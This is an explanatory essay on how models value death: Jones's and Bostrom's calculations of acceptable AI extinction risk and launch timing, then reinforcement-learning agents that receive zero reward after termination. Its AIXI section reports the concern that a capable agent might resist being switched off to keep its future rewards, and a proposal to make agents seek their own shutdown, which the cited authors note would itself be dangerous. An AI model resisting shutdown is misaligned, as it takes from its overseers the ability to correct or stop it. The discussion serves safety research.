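An AI that can make everyone rich might also cure diseases. Jones assumes that it cuts the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Utility of a year | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost logarithmic | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
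| 7 − 1/c | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With the bounded functions, halving the death rate matters far more than unlimited consumption. Consumption can raise the utility of a year only from 6 to 7, but the model doesn't limit the number of years. Lower mortality makes the future count for about 67 years instead of 50. With the utility function 7 − 1/c and unlimited consumption, the future is then worth 67 × 7 ≈ 467, compared with 50 × 6.5 = 325 without AI, so a 30% risk of extinction is acceptable.

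If AI only makes people richer, caring more about the future makes us more careful. When Jones discounts the future much less, the highest acceptable risk for unlimited consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. With less discounting, the future counts for about 182 years without AI and about 2,000 years with it.

This surprising result depends on what happens to births. In Jones's model, people have children at the same rate however long they live, so a lower death rate makes the population grow. In his simpler example, the same number of people are born every year. If they live twice as long, there are eventually twice as many people alive, and someone who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a 50% risk of extinction to bring this about. But if people who lived longer had fewer children, so that the population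 stayed the same size, longer lives would be good for the people who had them without increasing the total years lived or the total welfare.

Jones also acknowledges that his model treats a 10% chance of human extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and anyone who agrees should accept less risk than his tables allow.

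The same value of life can also justify spending a lot on safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that someone whose life is worth $10 million should pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's income per person in the United States. He finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year to reduce the risk from AI is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations count for nothing.

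### Superintelligence as surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), takes the trade between extinction and longer life much further. Bostrom considers when people alive today should want superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to be built. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone alive today will die of something. He thinks this comparison fits better than Russian roulette, which other writers have used.

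In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. Superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, whose yearly chance of dying in a rich country is about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If building it immediately carries a risk x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

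Death has a value of zero here, as it does on the health scale, so dying now is bad only because of the years it takes away. Even if we count immediate death as −400 years instead, the highest acceptable risk is still about 76%.

An upper bound on the utility of each year wouldn't lower the limit much either. With a utility of 7 − 1/c, no year can be worth more than 7, but 1,400 years at 7 are still worth far more than 40 years at 6. To get a much lower limit, we have to give less weight to additional years.

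Bostrom does this in two ways. He discounts later years, typically by 3% a year, and he makes the utility of T discounted years proportional to T^0.74. He takes the exponent from studies of people's choices about length of life, which usually put it between 0.65 and 0.85. We can use his formulas to see how much each change matters when the only choice is between building superintelligence now and never building it.

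| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 40 years against 1,400 | 97% |
| Later years discounted by 3% a year | 44% |
| Discounting, and life afterwards twice as good | 72% |
| All of these, and a utility of T^0.74 | 61% |

Discounting makes the largest difference because it leaves the centuries after the first almost worthless. Risk aversion lowers the limit by much less, only from 97% to 93% when we apply it to the simplest model without discounting.

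This is mild risk aversion. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and someone with a utility of T^0.74 would refuse it too. But without discounting, she would accept a 40% chance of immediate death for a 60% chance of doubling her remaining years. Many people who would refuse the coin flip would probably refuse this as well.

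The exponent also determines the value of death. Because 0^0.74 is 0, immediate death has a utility of zero, and Bostrom doesn't need to add a constant. The logarithm of the remaining years would also describe caution about length of life, but it would give immediate death a utility of minus infinity. A healthy person would then refuse any surgery that increased the risk of immediate death, however many years it offered, whereas under Bostrom's function enough extra years can justify some risk.

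### How long to wait

The heart patient in Bostrom's comparison can also wait for a better surgeon. If research makes superintelligence safer every year, waiting lowers the risk of a disaster, but some people die in the meantime. Suppose the risk starts at 50%. Without discounting or risk aversion, Bostrom's formula gives these results.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best time to wait | Risk at launch |
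|---|---|---|
| 1% of its current level | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

The wait is longest when the initial risk is high and research is slow but still worth waiting for. If research is very slow, waiting loses more lives than it saves, and if it is very fast, most of it is soon done, so the wait is short.

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then study and test it directly. In his more detailed models, the best course is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving development into secret military programs, and says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

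The best time to launch depends on the person. Someone who is old, ill or poor has less to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one. Bostrom also considers the view that a life of about seventy years is already full, so further years add little. On this view, many young people could lose most of a full life in a failed launch and would gain little from living to 1,000, so waiting much longer would be best.

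He rejects this view, arguing that extra years seem unattractive now mainly because of the illness and loneliness that often come with old age. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people still value their lives, but it is little evidence about whether the thousandth year would be worth as much as the eightieth.

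### What the surgery leaves out

In his calculations, Bostrom assumes that the worst result of a failed launch is death. Several commenters on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, the version of the paper he posted online for discussion, think failure could be much worse than that. An AI that obeyed a few powerful people might let them keep everyone else in servitude forever. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as the hoped-for life is good, the highest acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall from 97% to about 49%. If failure could mean either death or servitude, the limit would be somewhere in between, depending on how likely each was.

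Other commenters object that building superintelligence soon is not the only way to avoid dying. Medical research might greatly extend people's lives without it, and future doctors might be able to revive people whose brains had been preserved. Bostrom agrees that progress of this kind would make it better to wait, but he thinks medical progress has been slow and notes that very few people choose to have their brains preserved.

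The most common criticism is that the paper leaves out future generations. An earlier generation that reasoned the same way would have accepted a 97% risk of extinction for the same prize, and probably nobody alive today would have been born. One critic says this omission makes the paper's conclusions as irrelevant to public policy as advice for someone who doesn't mind killing people to save his own life.

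Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse this view all things considered, but thinks it could be one part of a more complicated moral view, so it is worth working out what follows from it. He also points out that governments spend far more on their own citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. The critics accept this, but say that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any.

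One of Bostrom's footnotes lets us read the risk as the expected share of people who would die. A commenter points out that the simplest model therefore treats a 97% chance of extinction the same as a plan that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. Almost everyone would find the second plan horrible, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations has a reason to think the 97% chance of extinction is worse, because the survivors of the second plan could still have children.

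Bostrom answered that the model shows only when superintelligence would raise life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing a dangerous technology isn't, and that the second plan would leave people with very unequal lives. These are good reasons to treat the two plans differently, but the model doesn't include them.

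People who care only about those now alive may still want more for them than long and pleasant lives. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom complains that Bostrom mostly ignores their other preferences, such as a wish that humanity should continue. He also thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Nobody could opt out of this risk the way a heart patient can refuse surgery. Bostrom's calculations don't answer this objection, because they give an average benefit for everyone and a person can reasonably refuse a gamble that would raise the average.

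One commenter supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live later, and found that this changed Bostrom's results a lot. In our example, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the same assumption delays the launch from about 9 years from now to about 22 and reduces the risk from 32% to 16%.

Giving future people the same weight as everyone else changes the answer much more. People now alive face an average 2.5% chance of death for each year of waiting, but humanity as a whole survives these deaths because other people are born. On this view, the main reason not to wait is that something else might cause our extinction first. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should accept more. If the risk of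 extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year, we should wait about 64 years in our example, until the risk from superintelligence has fallen to about 2%.

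## Learning agents whose reward stops at termination

Bostrom had to assign a value to immediate death before he could work out how long to wait, but learning agents often end up with a value for death that nobody chose. In reinforcement learning, an agent picks an action at each step, and its environment returns an observation and a number called the reward. The agent learns to choose actions that maximise its expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted.

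Many tasks have terminal states, such as a crash or a finished job. After reaching one, the agent stops acting and receives no more reward, so everything that follows adds 0 to the total. This is zero from now on, as in Hilda's case, because the rewards the agent has already received still count.

Whether that 0 is attractive depends on what the agent would receive by continuing. The agent has a reason to avoid the terminal state if every further step would bring a reward of 1, but to reach it as fast as possible if every step would bring −1. A designer who treats rewards as a convenient scale and subtracts a constant from all of them can therefore cause an agent that had protected itself to seek termination.

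### Death as missing probability

The clearest analysis of this problem concerns AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives more weight to simpler programs. It updates these weights as it observes what happens, and always takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could carry out this calculation, but AIXI is a useful model of a very capable learner. If its rewards are bounded and discounted, its total reward is bounded too, so de Blanc's result about undefined expected utilities doesn't affect it.

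The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. AIXI predicts using a weighted list of programs, but some programs get stuck and never produce another prediction. No algorithm can identify all of these programs in advance (the halting problem), so AIXI can't remove them from the list. If programs with 3% of the total weight produce nothing at the next step, the probabilities add up to only 0.97.

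Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing 3% as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step. In this theory, an agent is a rule that takes the history so far, ending with the latest observation and reward, and returns an action. If no new observation arrives, the rule has no input and the agent never acts again, so it seems natural to call this death.

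A more familiar way to model death is as a permanent state in which the agent receives the same observation and reward forever. Martin and colleagues prove that the two models are equivalent if that reward is 0. They start with an environment with missing probability and build a second one with an extra observation, which we can call the death signal. The death signal is assigned the missing probability, comes with a reward of 0, and repeats at every later step once it has appeared. Everything else has the same probability as before, so the probabilities in the second environment add up to 1.

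Any plan has the same expected total reward in the two environments. The histories in which the agent is still alive have the same probabilities and rewards in both, so they contribute the same amount. The histories that contain the death signal exist only in the second environment, and every step after the signal contributes 0. AIXI therefore behaves as if death had a utility of zero, although this number appears nowhere in its design.

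Two theorems follow almost immediately for an agent that already knows its true environment. An action that leads to certain and immediate death has a value of 0. Suppose that at least one other action has a value other than 0. If no reward is ever negative, that action must be worth more than 0, so the agent will not take the fatal one. If every reward is negative, every action that leaves the agent alive is worth less than 0, so the agent will take the fatal one. Death therefore has the lowest possible value when rewards range from 0 to 1 and the highest possible value when they range from −1 to 0.

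### Why shifting the rewards changes the choice

Adding a constant to every utility is normally harmless, but here the constant applies only to the steps when the agent is alive. Subtracting 1 from each reward lowers the total reward (before discounting) by 1,000 for an agent that survives a thousand steps, but by only 1 for an agent that survives a single step. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes the same effect in another kind of learning method, where a term that would otherwise be constant adds up only while the agent survives and so becomes a penalty for staying alive.

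*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) explains that if a task never ends, adding a constant to every reward changes the value of every state by the same amount, so it can't affect which action is best.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe a small "perilous" environment where the effect can be calculated. The agent can take a safe action, which gives a reward of 1, or a risky one, which gives 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the agent receives the reward. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third, and so on, so the weights add up to 1.

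An agent that always plays safe receives 1 at every step, so its total is 1. An agent that always takes the risk survives the first step with probability 1/2, the first two steps with probability 1/4, and so on. Its expected total is

2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3.

It should play safe. But suppose we now add the same number to both rewards.

| Added to both rewards | Safe reward | Risky reward | Value of playing safe | Value of taking the risk |
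|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| −3 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −0.33 |

Taking the risk is worth a third of the risky reward, so it is better whenever the risky reward is more than three times the safe one. Subtracting 0.75 from both rewards raises the ratio above three, even though both are still positive and the agent would still avoid certain death. A designer therefore needs to check more than whether rewards ever fall below zero.

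Like any rescaling, the shift doesn't change the agent's choice if it covers death too. Also subtracting 0.75 from the reward at each step after death would lower both values by 0.75, to 0.25 for playing safe and about −0.08 for taking the risk, so the agent would still play safe.

We could instead remove the missing probability, but the usual method makes the error of averaging only over the cases in which the agent survives. This method, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, divides each probability by their total so that they add up to 1 again. In the perilous environment, this turns the 1/2 chance of receiving 2 into certainty, so the risky action is worth 2 at every step.

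Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use the shift. A highly intelligent agent might resist being switched off, because it would lose future rewards. If all its rewards were negative, it would instead want to shut itself down. It would do so once it was intelligent enough to find a way, perhaps before it could threaten anyone. Designers would not have to specify in advance which behaviour should trigger the shutdown.

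They admit that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be difficult. The last row of the table shows that an agent with negative rewards also prefers actions that have only a chance of killing it, so it may try things that endanger everyone nearby before it finds a safe way to shut itself down.

### Death or ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter question whether missing probability has much to do with death. Probability goes missing because some of the programs on the agent's list stop making predictions. This could mean that the agent's history is about to end, or that those programs are bad at predicting. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying.

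They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance. If 3% of the probability is missing, the agent doesn't know what to expect in that 3% of cases, and any way of filling the gap is consistent with its beliefs. A cautious agent can then judge each plan by its lowest expected utility across all ways of filling the gap. Mathematicians call this lowest value a Choquet integral.

In the perilous environment, no reward is lower than 1, so the worst that can follow a failed prediction is a reward of 1 at every later step. Taking the risk is then worth 4/3, with 2/3 from the cases in which predictions continue and 2/3 from the cases in which they fail. Playing safe is worth only 1, so the agent takes the risk. Subtracting 0.75 from both rewards now lowers the worst case by 0.75 as well. Taking the risk is then worth about 0.58 and playing safe 0.25, so the agent makes the same choice.

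If 0 is one of the possible rewards and none is negative, the worst case is a reward of 0 forever, which is what death was worth before. Wyeth and Hutter prove that each plan then has the same value under both methods, so we couldn't tell from such an agent's choices whether it was treating the gap as death or as ignorance.

The worst case depends on which rewards we list as possible. If we add 0 to the list for the perilous environment, the value of taking the risk falls from 4/3 to 2/3 and the agent switches to playing safe. This happens even if the environment never gives a reward of 0, which seems odd. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst, and that someone might find a better-motivated way to distribute the missing probability. An advantage of their method is that, for suitable utility functions and environments, a program can approximate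 a plan's value ever more closely from below. This isn't generally possible under the death interpretation if some rewards are negative.

Their most general proposal replaces rewards with a utility for every possible history, including those that stop, so death no longer has to have a single value. An agent like the mother in the burning house could assign a high utility to a history that ends just after it saves the child and a low utility to one that ends just before. The probabilities of all the histories, finished and unfinished, sum to 1, so the agent maximises ordinary expected utility.

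The one restriction on this freedom is that two histories that are the same for long enough must have almost the same utility. Otherwise, there may be no best plan. Wyeth and Hutter imagine an agent that receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t. It should press the button at some point, but it always does better by waiting one more step. The card player had the same trouble choosing when to stop, but here the problem arises even though utility never exceeds 1.

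AIXI can also represent only one kind of death, in which its observations stop. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is running her mind. AIXI can't expect something in its environment to change how it makes decisions, which could happen to any real machine that someone can damage or reprogram.

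### Surviving as evidence of safety

The agent in the two theorems knew its true environment. AIXI has to learn about its environment from experience, and it can't learn from its own death.

Suppose an agent must press a lever at every step. It thinks the lever either is harmless or has a 10% chance of killing it at each press, and it gives each possibility a probability of 50%. The two possibilities are otherwise identical. Surviving a press is certain if the lever is harmless and 90% likely if it isn't, so each press the agent survives makes it more confident that the lever is harmless.

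| Presses survived | Chance of surviving them if the lever is dangerous | Agent's belief that it is dangerous | Estimated risk of the next press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 12% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

Martin and colleagues prove that this happens to AIXI in general. For any risky environment, there is a safe version in which the agent never dies and everything else happens with the same relative frequency. AIXI's belief in the risky environment never rises relative to its belief in the safe version, and it falls every time the agent survives a real risk of death. In the long run, AIXI's estimate of the chance that its next action will kill it goes to zero, whatever the true chance is.

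The agent's reasoning is sound given its evidence. If many such agents each pressed a lever fifty times, and half the levers were harmless, about 99.5% of the surviving agents would have harmless levers. The few survivors with dangerous levers would be just as confident as the rest, but their next press would carry a 10% risk of death that they believed was one in 2,000. Further experience could not correct them, because the only event that would reveal the danger would also kill them.

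An agent that avoids danger doesn't become overconfident in this way. In another of Martin and colleagues' examples, AIXI stands near a cliff where jumping means certain death. It never jumps, so it can go on believing that jumping would kill it. It becomes certain that it will live forever if it carries on as it is, but not that it is immortal. This also affects the idea of a suicidal agent that shuts itself down, because if its first attempts fail by chance, it will become more confident that the method doesn't work.

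Self-driving cars have a similar problem. Some rely on world models, which take the current camera view and generate a video of what will happen if the car follows a given path. Nearly all the recorded drives used to train these models ended safely, often because a human driver braked in time. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) reports a test of two such models on 100 recorded drives that ended in a crash. Half a second before the collision, one model predicted it in 9% of cases and the other in 12%. In the remaining cases, the generated video might show the car slowing down, contrary to the given path, or a van that was about to hit it fading out of the picture.

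A new model, also trained on videos of real accidents using a method that emphasised other road users, predicted the crash in 86% of cases. It gave false alarms on 8% of ordinary clips from the accident collection, compared with 2% for each of the older models. When the researchers moved a dummy pedestrian into the path of a real van, the new model led to a decision to brake every time, while one of the older models did so only 30% of the time.

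The cars have an advantage over AIXI because they can learn from other cars' crashes. AIXI learns only from its own history, which never contains its own death.

### Imitators that won't finish

The implicit zero also affects agents that people build. In adversarial imitation learning, a program called a discriminator learns to tell an expert's actions from a learner's, and the learner receives a higher reward the more its actions look like the expert's. If D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert, two common formulas for the reward are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Both increase with D.

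*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows that the sign of the rewards can bias a learner toward prolonging or ending an episode, because it receives 0 after the episode ends. Positive rewards give it a reason to stay alive even if the task is to finish quickly, while negative rewards give it a reason to finish quickly even if the task is to stay alive.

They illustrate the first problem with a task that has a start, a middle and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the middle, then to the goal. The learner does the same, but first goes back from the middle to the start once. The step from start to middle makes up half of the expert's actions and half of the learner's, so the discriminator can't distinguish the two and D is 1/2. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's actions but only a quarter of the learner's, so D is 2/3. The expert never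 takes the step back, so D is 0 for that step.

With the positive formula, the rewards for these three steps are about 0.3, 0.477 and 0. If each later step counts for 0.99 times as much as the one before, the totals are

expert: 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.477 ≈ 0.77,

learner: 0.3 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.3 + 0.97 × 0.477 ≈ 1.06.

The learner wastes two steps and so gets more reward than the expert it is supposed to copy. If the rewards stayed the same, it would get even more by never reaching the goal, since going back and forth forever would be worth about 15.

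Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call this "survival bias" and the opposite tendency, to quit early, "termination bias". They consider a simplified discriminator that gives a fixed reward for every action the expert would take and nothing for any other. Looping forever then yields more reward than finishing the task whenever the discount factor, the weight of each step relative to the one before, is at least 0.618. In practice it is usually close to 1.

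The bias can also make a bad learner look good. Kostrikov and colleagues tested a discriminator that had learned nothing and always gave D = 1/2, so the learner received the same positive reward whatever it did. The task was to make a simulated one-legged robot hop without falling over. The learner saw no demonstrations, and its only incentive was to avoid falling, which would have stopped the reward, but it still reached about a third of the expert's score.

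### Learning what the end is worth

Kostrikov and colleagues replace the implicit reward of 0 after termination with a learned one. They add an explicit state after the end of each episode, mark it so that the discriminator can distinguish it, and have the discriminator score it like any other state. The reward for this state rises if the expert usually finishes and the learner doesn't, because reaching it then resembles expert behaviour, and falls if the expert keeps going while the learner keeps falling over.

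They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach for a block or push one block next to another. People in virtual-reality headsets provided the demonstrations. The learner failed completely when it used the positive formula and the implicit 0, even with 600 demonstrations, but it quickly learned both tasks when it used the learned final reward. Their method also needed about a tenth as much practice as earlier ones on average, but this came from reusing old experience, not from changing the value of the end.

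The remedy gives every ending the same reward, which is a problem when an episode can end in either success or failure. Jena and colleagues tested several rewards in small grid worlds. In one world, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and only reaching the goal ends the episode. In another, opening any of four differently coloured doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In a third, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or touches lava.

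| Reward | Success with key and door | Success with four doors | Success with lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 93% | 85% |
| Learned final reward | 83% | 26% | 76% |
| Positive or negative | 100% | 97% | 97% |

With a single learned final reward, the agent opened the red door about as often as it would have by choosing at random. It had learned that the expert's episodes end, but not that it matters how they end. Giving the mother the same utility for dying whether or not her child survives is the same mistake.

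The best results came from the formula log D − log(1 − D), which is positive for actions that look like the expert's and negative for the rest. Looping then loses as much reward as it gains, and ending an episode the wrong way doesn't help the agent. But Kostrikov and colleagues had found that, with the same formula, the discriminator can easily tell almost all of a learner's actions from the expert's early in training, so nearly all the rewards are negative and the learner learns to end the episode as soon as it can. They saw this in tasks where the agent has to stay alive, whereas Jena and colleagues used tasks it has to finish. Neither remedy is clearly better for every kind of task, and the grid-world results come from only three training runs per method.

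Some biases come from details of the code. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two simple tests in *DERAIL* in which the agent can move back and forth between two states for ten steps or end the episode early. In one test every state gives a reward of 1, so the agent should keep going. In the other every state gives −1, so it should stop. They ran three published implementations of the same imitation algorithm. Two matched the expert in the first test and did worse than random in the second, and the third did the opposite. Someone who ran only one of the tests might have concluded that a biased program worked perfectly.

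Freire and colleagues also tested a method that learns rewards from comparisons between pairs of short clips of behaviour. The program they used compared clips of equal length and ignored whether an episode had ended. In these tests, every clip of a given length had the same total reward, so the comparisons contained no information and the agent kept the random rewards it started with. It did as well as an expert in some runs and no better than chance in others.

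### Whether zero means "no information"

Programmers usually set the value after termination to 0 because they have no data about what would have happened next, and 0 seems neutral. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, argues that 0 is neutral only if rewards average zero. It makes termination look worse than an ordinary state if rewards are mostly positive, and better if they are mostly negative.

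He tested this on a simulated cart that has to balance two linked poles. The original rewards are positive, up to a maximum of 10, and the episode ends if the poles fall. In a second version, he subtracted 10 from every reward. The table shows average scores for one learning algorithm, and a second algorithm gave a similar pattern.

| Value after termination | Original rewards | Rewards minus 10 |
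|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5,501 | 36 |
| Kobayashi's method | 8,003 | 6,020 |

Kobayashi describes the score of 36 as a failure to learn, but in a sense the agent did learn. Every step with the poles upright now had a negative reward, so the best policy was to end the episode quickly by letting them fall. The designer wrongly assumed that subtracting 10 from the reward left the task unchanged.

His method always sets the value after termination somewhat below the agent's estimate of what it would have received if the episode had continued. Ending an episode therefore never looks better to the agent than continuing, whether rewards are positive or negative. But the method also lowers the value of successes that end the episode, so the agent may keep searching for something better. In a task where a simulated arm has to reach a target, one version of the method scored −11.4, compared with −8.6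 when the value after termination was set to zero, as is usual. The method suits tasks in which most endings are failures.

Kobayashi also tested his method on a real robot, a chain of five motorised joints that hangs from a bar and has to swing in a coordinated way. All its rewards were negative, and the episode ended if a motor drew too much current. When termination had the usual value of zero, the robot learned to overload its motors as fast as possible. When he didn't treat termination specially at all, it kept overloading them, apparently because its rewards contained no information about what had gone wrong. The robot learned to swing only with his method.

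Some recent work on other kinds of AI avoids the zero for similar reasons. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a guide to building language models that work through problems step by step, uses a second model to estimate how promising each partial solution is. By definition, nothing of value can follow the last step, but the guide advises against training the second model to output 0 there. The second model should predict how likely the finished answer is to be correct, and a 0 for every finished answer would not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

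*Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) describes an agent that learns to choose ventilator settings for patients in intensive care, where the aim is to end the episode. One of its rewards is based on the number of days a patient spends free of the ventilator. Giving the agent a final reward like this at every step would normally make it prefer longer episodes, which here could mean keeping patients on the ventilator. This reward avoids the problem because it shrinks to zero as the episode approaches its maximum length. A reward for survival doesn't shrink this way, so the designers consider it unsuitable to give at every step.

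### When a crash isn't the end

Assigning zero value after termination can also be wrong because the agent hasn't really died. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive around a track as fast as it could. When it hit a wall, a separate program backed it away, and it was usually driving again within a few seconds. Standard practice still treats each collision as the end of the episode, so the car learns as if it would receive no more rewards after a crash. Honda and colleagues call this a hidden collision penalty, because it adds to the penalty they deliberately included in the reward. The faster the car recovers, the more the hidden penalty overstates the reward lost in a crash.

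They treat a crash as a delay that lasts only as long as recovery takes. In their simulations, recovery took 38 steps on average, and each step counted for 0.99 times as much as the one before. Since 0.99³⁸ is about 0.68, a crash should reduce the value of driving on by about 32%, instead of 100%. They also tried treating recovery as instant.

| Treatment of a crash in training | Average score in simulation | Test runs that ended in a crash |
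|---|---|---|
| As the end | 52.9 | 70% |
| As costing the recovery time | 139.7 | 3% |
| As costing no time | 11.1 | 100% |

A car that treated every crash as death crashed in 70% of its test runs, while a car that treated a crash as a delay almost never did. Honda and colleagues think this is because a value that drops sharply to almost nothing just before a collision is hard to learn. The first car's estimates smoothed out the drop, so they were least accurate when it was closest to the wall. A shallower drop is easier to learn, and the second car's estimates located the danger more accurately.

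The result in the second row also depends on subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward, which keeps the car's estimates stable. Without this subtraction, the score was only 47.4. The subtraction doesn't distort the car's choices, because the task never ends and the shift applies to both recovery and driving steps.

On a real track, the new method scored 68.3 and the standard one 3.9, although each result comes from a single training run. With a different learning algorithm, the new method improved the score on two of three simulated tracks and lowered it on the third.

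Honda and colleagues assume that the car can always recover. If one crash in ten wrecked it permanently, the car would lose all of its future value in that crash and 32% in each of the other nine, or about 39% per crash on average.
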